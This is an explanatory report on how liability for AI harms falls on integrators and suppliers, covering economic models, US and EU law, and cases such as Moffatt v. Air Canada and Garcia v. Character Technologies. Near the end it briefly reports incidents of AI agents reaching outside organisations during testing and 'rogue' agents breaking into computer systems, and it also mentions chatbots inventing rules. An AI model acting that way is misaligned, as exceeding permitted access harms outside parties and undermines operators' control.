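# How liability on the final integrator affects the safety effort of AI component suppliers

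## How AI products are assembled and how liability is meant to induce care

Most AI products are built by several firms. Suppliers train a general-purpose model, collect data, or write the software that connects the model to the outside world. The last firm, the integrator, combines these components into a product and offers it to users. When the product causes harm, the integrator often pays most or all of the damages. Lawyers and economists disagree about how this affects the suppliers' safety effort, meaning whatever a firm spends or does to make harm less likely or less severe.

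The network of firms behind these products is large. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 providers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that many firms build on, and searches news articles, press releases and company blogs for ties to other organisations. More than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 yielded about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 after excluding those that rarely appear. The data omit private deals, so the real network is bigger. Many firms also hold several roles. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot, so it is a supplier in one product and the integrator in another.

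### One product, from training data to passenger

Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about fares, refunds and rebooking. The assistant tells a passenger that she can claim a discount after her flight, but the airline's policy requires her to claim it beforehand, so she loses the discount.

Some of the assistant's training data came from vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor, which source and label data. A vendor can check where its material comes from, supervise its labellers and throw out bad examples. It can also write a datasheet, which records what a dataset contains, how the vendor obtained it and how buyers should use it. The vendor knows better than anyone how careful the work was, though it probably has no idea that an airline will one day depend on it.

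The model provider trains the foundation model and does the most general safety work, such as training it further to decline to give unqualified advice and having people test whether they can make it misbehave. If the airline uses an API, a connection for sending queries to a model that the provider runs, the provider keeps much of its control and can block prohibited uses technically as well as forbid them by contract, as Brown notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023). A provider that hands over the model itself gives up much of this control. In both cases, developers know their models' limitations and common failures but do not know how customers will use them, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026).

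The provider's effort reaches every product built on the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the example of competing travel agencies with chatbots, and writes the effective amount of safety training behind firm i's product as

kᵢ + (n + 1)^ρ

Here n is the number of training examples the provider adds, and kᵢ is the number integrator i adds. The exponent ρ discounts the provider's examples because the integrator's own are closer to its task. Every integrator's sum includes the same n, so if the provider adds too few examples, every product falls short and each integrator would have to make up the difference separately.

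Next the model may be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, perhaps several years of the airline's customer service chats. The airline may do this itself or buy the assistant from a chatbot company, which is then a supplier to the airline and a customer of the model provider. Whoever does the fine-tuning can test the model before and after, and has good reason to. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such modifications can compromise the provider's safety features, and that a firm can raise the risk without meaning to. The firm may not know enough about the underlying model to spot the damage, and the provider cannot predict every change its customers will make.

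The next components are the tools, the software the assistant uses to look up a booking, search the policy pages or issue a refund. A tool maker can limit what its tool permits, require confirmation before a payment, keep logs and repair flaws quickly. It knows its own code, but perhaps not all the code its tool depends on. Brown cites researchers who showed that a flaw in numpy, a library for numerical work, could crash applications built on the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, which depended on 97 such modules.

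The airline has the most control over the finished product. It picks the components, writes the assistant's standing instructions, decides whether the assistant may state refund rules or only link to them, and can switch the assistant off. It also knows its fares and its passengers, but it tends to lack skill in AI. According to Brown, a company that buys in a system may understand it in outline and still be unable to monitor its risks or correct errors in the underlying model. Reed and colleagues explain why risks from further up the supply chain can stay hidden from such a company. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and sometimes they don't realise they have created a risk. Other risks appear only in use, because they arise when components interact. More generally, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes each firm as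 able to see and control little beyond the components it manages itself.

The passenger can check the assistant's answer against the published policy, if she thinks to, but she has no way to tell whose model produced the answer.

Finding the fault afterwards is hard even for the firms. The wrong rule may come from an old web page in the training data, from fine-tuning on chats that predate a policy change, from a search tool that fetched the wrong document, or from the airline's own instructions. The model may also have made up a plausible rule. Hopkins argues in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would let firms easily isolate and correct a failure. Brown reports a practical remedy, which is to save a time-stamped copy of the system from when the harm occurred, as already happens with self-driving vehicles.

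### The legal terms

A firm is negligent if it owed the injured person a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused an injury that courts recognise. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) adds that a defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have foreseen. American courts have also been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, the only kind of loss the passenger in the example has suffered.

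Under strict liability, a firm pays no matter how careful it was. The usual example is product liability, where a commercial seller pays for injuries from a product that was defective when sold. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one casting, while a design defect is a fault in the design itself. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for American judges published in 1998, judges assess designs by weighing risk against utility. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in a policy newsletter, describes that test as more like negligence than strict liability. Every copy of a model is the same, so most faults in models would presumably count as design defects, and strict liability for them may be less strict than its name suggests.

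Often more than one firm is at fault. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them, and contribution lets the firm that paid recover shares from the others. Ontario's Negligence Act, which the Law Commission of Ontario quotes, contains both rules. The firms share the loss among themselves by degree of fault, but only "in the absence of any contract express or implied", so they can agree to a different arrangement. The law firm Kennedys stresses in *The consequences of being even 1% liable* that a defendant with little fault and substantial assets may have to pay the victim everyone's share.

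An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else's loss, and in supply agreements it often covers only claims by third parties, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Art of Holding Harmless*. The firm making the promise typically also has to take over the defence of the claim. Courts sometimes grant indemnity on grounds of fairness, without a written promise. Another law firm, Marler Clark, gives the example of a bicycle shop that pays a customer for a defective bicycle and then sues the manufacturer to get its money back.

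### What liability is for

These rules compensate victims, and occasionally they punish. Their economic purpose is to make firms take care, and the standard model of how they do it is short. In the version that Shavell gives in *liability for accidents* (2008), a firm spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The total cost to society is

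x + p(x)h

that is, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. A firm that must pay h after every accident faces the same sum, so it chooses x* out of self-interest. It takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, and otherwise leaves it. Negligence gives the same result if courts set the required care at x*, since a firm that meets the standard pays only for its care and a firm that falls short pays for the harm too. But courts then have to work out x* and observe what the firm did, whereas under strict liability they need only observe the harm.

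A firm that pays nothing for harm faces only the first term, x, so liability gives it no reason to spend anything on care. Any reason must come from customers, contracts, regulators, its reputation, or the conscience of its staff. Customers could be enough in principle. Shavell notes that if they knew the risks perfectly, they would pay less for risky products, and firms would take the right care without liability. A supplier's customer is a business, which ought to judge components better than a passenger judges a chatbot, but the airline is still far from knowing the risks perfectly.

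When two parties can prevent an accident, its probability depends on the care of both. Shavell analyzes this case for an injurer and a victim. If the injurer pays for all harm, it takes the right care given what the victim does, but the victim expects full compensation and so has no reason to be careful. The worry about concentrated liability follows the same reasoning, with the integrator as the injurer and the supplier as the party that has no reason to be careful. But Shavell assumes that the injurer and the victim have no contract, while a supplier and an integrator do, and they can put safety into its terms and price. Expected damages can then move from the integrator to the supplier through prices, warranties, indemnities or lost orders. This report calls that pass-through, and much of the disagreement is about how well it works.

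Liability also depends on the firm being able to pay. A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it may cause has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take on risky business. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and its weak incentive is the insolvency problem. This problem matters for AI because the firms that adapt models are often smaller than the firms that train them, as Reed and colleagues observe, so liability may fall on the party less able to pay. Joint and several liability does not reliably solve this problem. Kornhauser and Revesz (2000), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, conclude that whether it deters better than the alternative rule depends on how solvent the defendants are.

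Liability affects how much a firm sells as well as how carefully it works. In Shavell's model, volume is optimal when the benefit of the last unit equals the cost of care, x*, plus the expected harm, p(x*)h. Under strict liability the firm pays both. Under negligence a careful firm pays only x*, so it sells too much. An airline worried about strict liability might restrict its assistant to questions about baggage, which would reduce harm without making any component safer. A supplier's exit from the market is also a change in volume and is not, by itself, evidence about its care. Negligence also gives firms too little reason to do things that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development, which is Shavell's example. For a model provider, research on making models safer could be a large part of safety effort.

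### How liability becomes concentrated on integrators

The law itself is one route by which liability can reach the final integrator. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an AI developer. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's account of its final statement in *New tech, old law part 2* (2026), the trust could not escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because it cannot delegate its duty to the patient. Such duties are rare, but an organisation may also be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, which is close to what the airline does. Judges could also look further up the chain. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that they weigh factors including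 the firms' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, and whether a component supplier should have foreseen the particular use.

Contracts can put more of the loss on one party even where the law would spread it. The hospital trust could seek a contribution from the developer, but the contract between them may limit or prevent the claim. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important framework for liability in most commercial settings. A supplier can insist on a cap on what the integrator can recover from it, or ask the integrator for an indemnity. These terms don't bind the victim, who has no contract with the supplier and can still sue it if the law allows.

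In practice, the passenger may never try to sue the supplier. She bought her ticket from the airline and talked to an assistant on its website, so she sues the airline. Brown quotes researchers who say outsiders have no legal or technical means of uncovering the supply chains behind online services, and describes a maker of gunshot-detection systems that shielded its internal records even in court cases. Tracing a fault also costs money, and hiring an expert isn't worthwhile to recover a small discount. This can severely weaken a supplier's incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, if a firm pays for only a fraction q of the harms it causes, damages for a harm h would have to rise to h/q to restore its incentive. A supplier that pays one time in ten would therefore need to owe ten times the harm.

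The way to make a supplier liable depends on why it avoids liability. Better disclosure could help a victim who cannot find the supplier, but it would not change a liability cap.

Views differ on whether suppliers spend too little on safety when the integrator pays damages. The right amount is the one that minimises the total cost of care and expected harm. One view is that integrator liability is enough, because a firm that expects to pay damages will pay more for safe components and stop buying unsafe ones. Another is that suppliers will spend too little, because integrators cannot observe much of their effort and contracts pass only part of the loss back to them. A third is that the law should shield suppliers, because liability for products they neither design nor control would raise prices and drive useful components off the market.

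## Who is legally liable today when an AI component fails

The worry about suppliers' safety effort assumes that the integrator is liable and its suppliers mostly are not, which is true only of some harms. In both the United States and the European Union, a person physically injured by an AI product may be able to sue the firm that made the faulty component. A person who only loses money, like the airline passenger, can usually recover it only from the integrator.

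### The component parts doctrine

American judges worked out their rule on components in cases about machines, vehicles and chemicals. Section 5 of the Third Restatement of Torts states it as the component parts doctrine. The seller of a component is liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

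A supplier is not liable for a dangerous product built with its part if the part itself is sound and the supplier left the integration to the buyer. The same switch may end up in a toaster or a crane. If its maker were liable for both, it would need experts to check the designs of all its customers, who know their own products better and are already responsible for them. Sellers of raw materials have the same protection, so a sand supplier is not liable when a builder uses its sand to make bad concrete.

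This rule is hard to apply to a foundation model. Like sand, a model goes into many products that its maker never sees. But a provider that runs the model itself can watch how customers use it and change it after the sale, which a sand supplier cannot do. It is also hard to say when the model itself is defective. If it encourages self-harm in every product built on it, the fault is clearly in the model. But if it invents a refund rule because an airline never gave it the policy pages, a court might well decide that the model worked as such models do and hold the airline liable.

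*AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, by Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning and implementation. It draws on the law of components and raw materials for principles that would apply to the firms at each stage, including sellers of labelled data. Judges would weigh expertise, timing, foreseeability, the setting in which the system operates and how far each firm took part in the harmful outcome. On those factors, a provider that tunes its model together with a hospital looks closer to an accident than one that sells general access to a travel start-up. Because the factors have no fixed weights, a supplier deciding how much testing to do cannot easily use them to work out what it would owe.

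Botero Arcila also wrote a report for Mozilla that proposes a baseline rule under which firms along the supply chain would share liability if the victim can show fault. The victim would get a lighter burden of proof and better access to evidence. Courts and regulators would reserve stricter rules, such as product liability, for some cases.

The component parts doctrine applies only to products, and American law has not settled whether software is one. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but the definition can also cover other things that people buy and use in a similar way. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) reports that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, and that product liability differs from state to state. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey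 doubt that one liability rule would work for all AI. They would apply negligence to some uses, product liability to others, and strict liability or special statutes to the rest.

Section 5 covers harm to people and property, so the passenger's lost discount falls outside it even if the model was at fault.

### What courts have done with integrators and suppliers

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied, incorrectly, that a traveller could claim the lower fare after the flight. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*) and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites the decision as authority on a deployer's responsibility,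 because the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

No supplier was a party to the case. The tribunal did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, because it held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed. The decision does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether the airline could have recovered its loss from a supplier, though C$812 would hardly have justified the legal fees.

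In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of screening software but not the employers that used it. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, and he sued Workday alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, as Blycha and colleagues also record. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday's software part of the job of rejecting candidates. The court gave weight to Mobley's allegation that the software did more than apply the employers' own criteria by rote. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided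 whether the software discriminates.

A tool maker can therefore be the main defendant when its tool takes over a decision that the law regulates. The plaintiff does not have to show that software is a product or that anyone was physically injured. But this liability comes from the wording of employment statutes, so a passenger given bad advice about a fare could not rely on it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) comes closest to testing the component parts doctrine on an AI model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including her claim that Google had made a component of the app.

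At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to liability. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google, where both founders had worked, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without the cloud service and specialised chips that Google supplied under a partnership from 2023. She said the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led her son to read too much into its words. The judge found these allegations enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

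In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson denied that the company created, designed or managed the Character.AI app "or any component part of it".

The ruling has limits. The judge wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. That reasoning would protect a laboratory if a start-up copied its published research. The judge also contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a seat maker in an earlier case, which had designed seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found no substantial participation, and noted that suppliers design most components to work within a finished product.

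A provider that sells standard access through an API is probably more like the seat maker than like Google. Google had employed the app's founders and received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) in return for its cloud service. In 2024 it took a licence to the app's model in a $2.7 billion deal that brought the founders back. But the judge also counted chips and cloud infrastructure as signs of participation, and large AI companies supply both to many smaller ones.

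Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, expects close partnerships, with exclusive terms or joint design, to attract more claims of this kind, and suggests that suppliers could require safety tests or content filters before a customer puts their model into a consumer product. The suggestion is sensible, but a supplier that sets terms for the integration is also taking part in it, which may count against it under the doctrine. The Restatement's commentary reduces this problem a little, since it does not treat technical advice about a component as substantial participation on its own. A cautious supplier may still decide that it is safest to publish instructions and stay out of its customers' designs.

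The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of LaMDA, the company's earlier conversational model. So a supplier that studies its model's risks creates evidence that a plaintiff can use later, but failing to study them may itself be negligent. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these concerns matters more to a company's lawyers.

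In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle the claims against Google, so no jury will decide them. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Anyone with a new claim over the app now faces the insolvency problem. The integrator cannot pay in full, and whether a victim recovers much may depend on whether a court will treat a richer company as the maker of a component.

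Suits against AI companies over their own chatbots, such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, raise a different question because the supplier and the integrator are the same firm.

### The European directive on defective products

European legislation settles more of these questions explicitly. The European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products, but an earlier product that is substantially modified after that date, including by a software update, counts as a new one.

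Software is a product under the directive. The recitals, its introductory explanatory paragraphs, explicitly mention AI systems and include software accessed over a network. Liability does not depend on fault, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

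The integrator is liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it built in or agreed to. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. Suppose a faulty vision model causes a household robot to injure someone, and the damages are €1 million. Under the directive, the victim can collect the full million from either the robot's maker or the model's maker. Whichever firm pays can then seek compensation from the other under national law. No contract, including a liability cap agreed between the two firms, can reduce what either owes the victim.

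The model's maker has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions. The defence might succeed if, for example, a toddler was hurt because the robot's maker had insisted on a version that ignores objects below a certain height. The American doctrine also distinguishes a defective part from a sound part used badly. In Europe, however, the supplier has to prove that the buyer's design was to blame, and it could lose just because it lacks good records of what the buyer asked for.

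An integrator may agree by contract not to seek recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies. According to the recitals, this exception is justified by the software sector's need for innovation, and the integrator is liable for the whole product anyway.

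In the robot example, a small firm with such a waiver pays nothing if the victim sues only the robot's maker. If the victim sues the firm directly, it still has to pay, though it can then seek a share from the robot's maker. The waiver therefore blocks one of the main ways to pass liability back to suppliers, for those least able to pay large damages. The directive has no equivalent provision for larger suppliers and leaves recourse against them to national law.

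The directive also makes it easier to prove a case when people outside the firms cannot trace the fault. Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim shows that it is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut these presumptions, but a supplier is now less protected by the difficulty of tracing a fault to its component, which was one practical reason to expect that the integrator alone would pay.

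### When the supplier is more exposed than the integrator

The directive covers products but not services, so the supplier of an AI system can face stricter liability than the organisation that uses it, which is the reverse of the usual worry. The European Law Institute gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to look for cancer. The system misses a patient's cancer, treatment comes too late and the patient dies. The AI system is a product, so its developer is liable without fault if the system was defective. The hospital used the system to provide a service, so the directive does not apply to it, and it can be liable only under national rules on contract or negligence.

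The Institute tentatively distinguishes a product from a service by asking who the main user of the software is. It suggests looking at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the output. A companion chatbot is clearly a product on this test, because the customer does all of these things. The test gives conflicting signs for the airline's assistant, because the passenger types the questions but the airline chose the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

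The directive compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not compensate purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If an integrator builds such software into a product that it sells, the integrator bears all of the liability for the software's defects under the directive.

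Data vendors are the hardest case. Information is not a product under the directive, and the European Law Institute concludes that data as such is not one either. A continuous feed, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component because the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. A set of training examples does not fit well as either data as such or a continuous feed. A victim's lawyer could point out that the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that goes into a product. The vendor would reply that the examples shaped the model but are not in it.

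Model providers might similarly argue that they are not liable for harmful output because it is information, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*. In *Krone*, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for printing harmful health advice, since the advice was information and the paper it was printed on was harmless. The MLex article also notes that *Krone* concerned a simple product and that a court could class a model as a component instead.

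The European Law Institute uses the example of a home remedy for a skin disease to distinguish two situations. A social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistypes the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A system that merely shows the post to someone else is in the same position as the newspaper in *Krone*. If the system instead generates the recipe itself from several sources and gives the time as eight hours, its own functioning has caused the injury, and the exception for information does not apply. Most of what foundation models do is generate content in this way, so on this reading the *Krone* argument would help their makers very little.

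### The AI Act and the directive that the Commission withdrew

In addition to liability after harm occurs, the EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply beforehand, some of which concern what suppliers must tell integrators. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Providers of many open-source models are exempt. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers of tools, services and components to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

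These duties do not entitle the integrator to damages, but they do help it learn what it is buying. They could also matter in court. Under the directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It is uncertain whether a gap in a provider's documentation would count as such a breach.

Fine-tuning complicates the division of duties. Under the product liability rules, a firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it on the market. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the same test should decide when a firm becomes a model provider under the AI Act and when it becomes a manufacturer for liability. Their test would combine a threshold for the computing power spent on the modification with a check on whether the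 modification created or increased a risk. The risk check matters because fine-tuning can compromise a provider's safety work.

Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the base model. If the copy behaves well under the same test, the fault probably lies with the firm that modified the model, and the original provider should generally not be liable unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. This comparison is useful for a single fault with a clear origin, but it would be less useful for a model whose weakness shows only after ordinary fine-tuning of the kind its provider invites.

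In 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. The directive would have harmonised the disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still governs most claims for financial loss and other harms outside the product rules, and Mozilla warns that businesses and consumers face different rules in 27 countries.

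Debate over liability rules has continued since the withdrawal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says several members of the European Parliament renewed their calls for such rules after incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

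### American statutes and bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute denies both suppliers and integrators the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. It does not shift liability between them, because each can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault.

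Two bills in Congress would shift liability for AI failures in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system much like a developer. The European Law Institute listed it as still pending in June 2026. The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would protect developers from many civil suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems for clients. In exchange, developers would have to publish details of how their models work and where they fail. The professional, as the last party in the chain, would still be exposed to liability.

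In the autumn of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents that break into computer systems liable under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing the day before, Hawley also called for product liability standards for developers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The bill's prospects are doubtful. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and with the White House.

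*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That override could remove AB 316, depending on its final wording. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

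The most thorough attempt to move liability up the supply chain is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026), a model bill with no legal force unless a state adopts it. It would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid that status only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, writing instructions for the model and connecting it to a firm's documents would not count as substantial alteration, so the model provider would still be a manufacturer after most of the changes the airline makes to its assistant.

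If a model is defective, the bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, each to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A firm that paid could seek contribution from the others, and courts would divide the loss according to each firm's causal role, its part in the defect, its access to information about the model's risks and how close its actions were to the harm. Access to information would usually increase the developer's share.

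According to the bill's findings, developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto businesses that have little ability to test a model. The bill would also void any promise to indemnify a developer for liability under the act, and any term that waives or limits claims under the act, which on a natural reading include an integrator's claim for contribution. The European directive protects the victim from such terms but leaves the firms mostly free to divide the loss between themselves. The model bill would remove much of that freedom, so it would have more effect on what the developer ultimately pays.

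Data vendors would largely fall outside the joint liability, which covers developers, distributors and deployers. A company that only labels examples is none of these, and a maker of tools would be covered only if it also deploys the model or passes on access to it.

For a physical injury, the position under the law now in force in the United States, and under the European rules for products from 9 December 2026, is roughly this:

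| Component | Who can be sued in the United States | Who can be sued in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, under the component parts doctrine if the court accepts the model as a product, or for negligence | The provider, without proof of fault; also a firm that substantially modifies the model and puts it on the market |
| Dataset | The vendor, for negligence; under the component parts doctrine only if the court accepts data as a component | The vendor of a continuous feed, without proof of fault; for fixed training data the answer is unclear |
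| Tool | The maker, on the same terms as a model provider | The maker, without proof of fault; if it is small, the integrator may have waived recourse |
| Any of these, once inside a product | The integrator, under product liability or for negligence | The integrator, without proof of fault; under national law if it only provides a service |

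## The view that liability on the integrator is enough

Some lawyers and economists see little harm in making only the integrator liable. The integrator chooses its suppliers and decides whether a vision model goes into a toy or into a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Even if victims never sue a supplier, integrators that expect to pay for accidents will press it for safer components.

### One defendant

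One argument for this view concerns the cost of suing. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with every claim directed first at a single operator. The operator is the firm that controls the system and profits from its use, and will often be the integrator.

Bertolini gives the example of a man who has lost both arms and drives with prostheses that use AI to read the signals of his nervous system. His car leaves the road and he dies. He may have made an ordinary driving mistake or missed a service appointment, the prostheses may have misread a signal, or a technician may have serviced them badly. Each explanation points to a different person and a different legal rule, and finding the right one is slow and expensive. Bertolini argues that joint and several liability would not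 solve this, because the difficulty is working out what happened. If a single operator is liable, the family knows whom to sue, and the operator can then seek recourse from the firms that contributed most to the accident.

Cheaper suits would restore some of the incentive to take care that a firm loses when victims rarely sue it. The later dispute over recourse is also between parties with the contracts, logs and engineers that the victim's family lacks. But Bertolini's main aim is compensation, and the study finds no evidence that Europe's product liability rules have made firms invest more in safety. It gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation. The claim that suppliers will take enough care therefore rests mostly on economic reasoning.

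### How damages become demand for safer components

Suppose a company builds a household robot around a supplier's vision model. Each robot has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $1,000,000, so the expected harm is $200 per robot. The supplier could halve that chance by spending another $40 per robot on testing. The testing is worth doing because it removes $100 of expected harm per robot.

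If the robot maker pays all damages, the testing saves it $100 per robot. It will pay a premium of up to $100 for the better-tested model, provided it can verify the work and put it in a contract. The supplier gains from any premium above $40, so the two companies have a gain of $60 to divide. The bargaining share is the fraction of that gain that goes to the supplier. With a share of one half, the premium is $70. A different share would change the premium, but the supplier would still do the testing.

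The same result appears in the standard economics of product liability. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, describes a buyer who looks at the "full price" of a product:

P = p + s + r(s)L

Here p is the ordinary cost of making a unit, s is the seller's spending on safety, r(s) is the chance of an injury and L is the loss. In Geistfeld's version the buyer is a consumer who may be injured, but an integrator can take the consumer's place because it bears the loss by paying damages. The testing lowers the full price of the vision model by $60, from p + $200 to p + $40 + $100. Competing suppliers have to offer the lowest full price, so they spend on safety until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar.

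If the law made the supplier pay the damages instead, the supplier would do the same testing to save itself $100. In a competitive market it would then charge p + $140, a price that includes the damages the robot maker would otherwise have paid directly. With a perfectly informed buyer, safety and the full price are the same under either rule.

This reasoning goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which considers a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the crops, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and keeping it means turning that money down. The rancher faces the same $3 cost in both cases and so keeps the same number of cattle. The law affects only whether the rancher or the farmer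 ends up richer. In the robot example, the integrator is in the farmer's position because it bears the loss, and the supplier is in the rancher's.

Coase assumed that bargaining cost nothing, and called the assumption "very unrealistic". Firms have to find each other, negotiate, draft contracts and inspect the work, so they will bargain only if the gain is larger than these costs. A company that sells 10,000 robots would gain $600,000 from an agreement on testing, enough to pay for lawyers and an inspector, but one that sells 50 would gain only $3,000. The argument is therefore more convincing for large integrators than for small ones.

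Small integrators may still benefit from the safety measures that large ones demand. Geistfeld cites research showing that sellers have reason to make their products safe if enough of their buyers are well informed, even if the rest are not. This finding is promising for foundation models because the provider's general safety work reaches every customer, but less so if a large customer negotiates private safeguards that the others never get.

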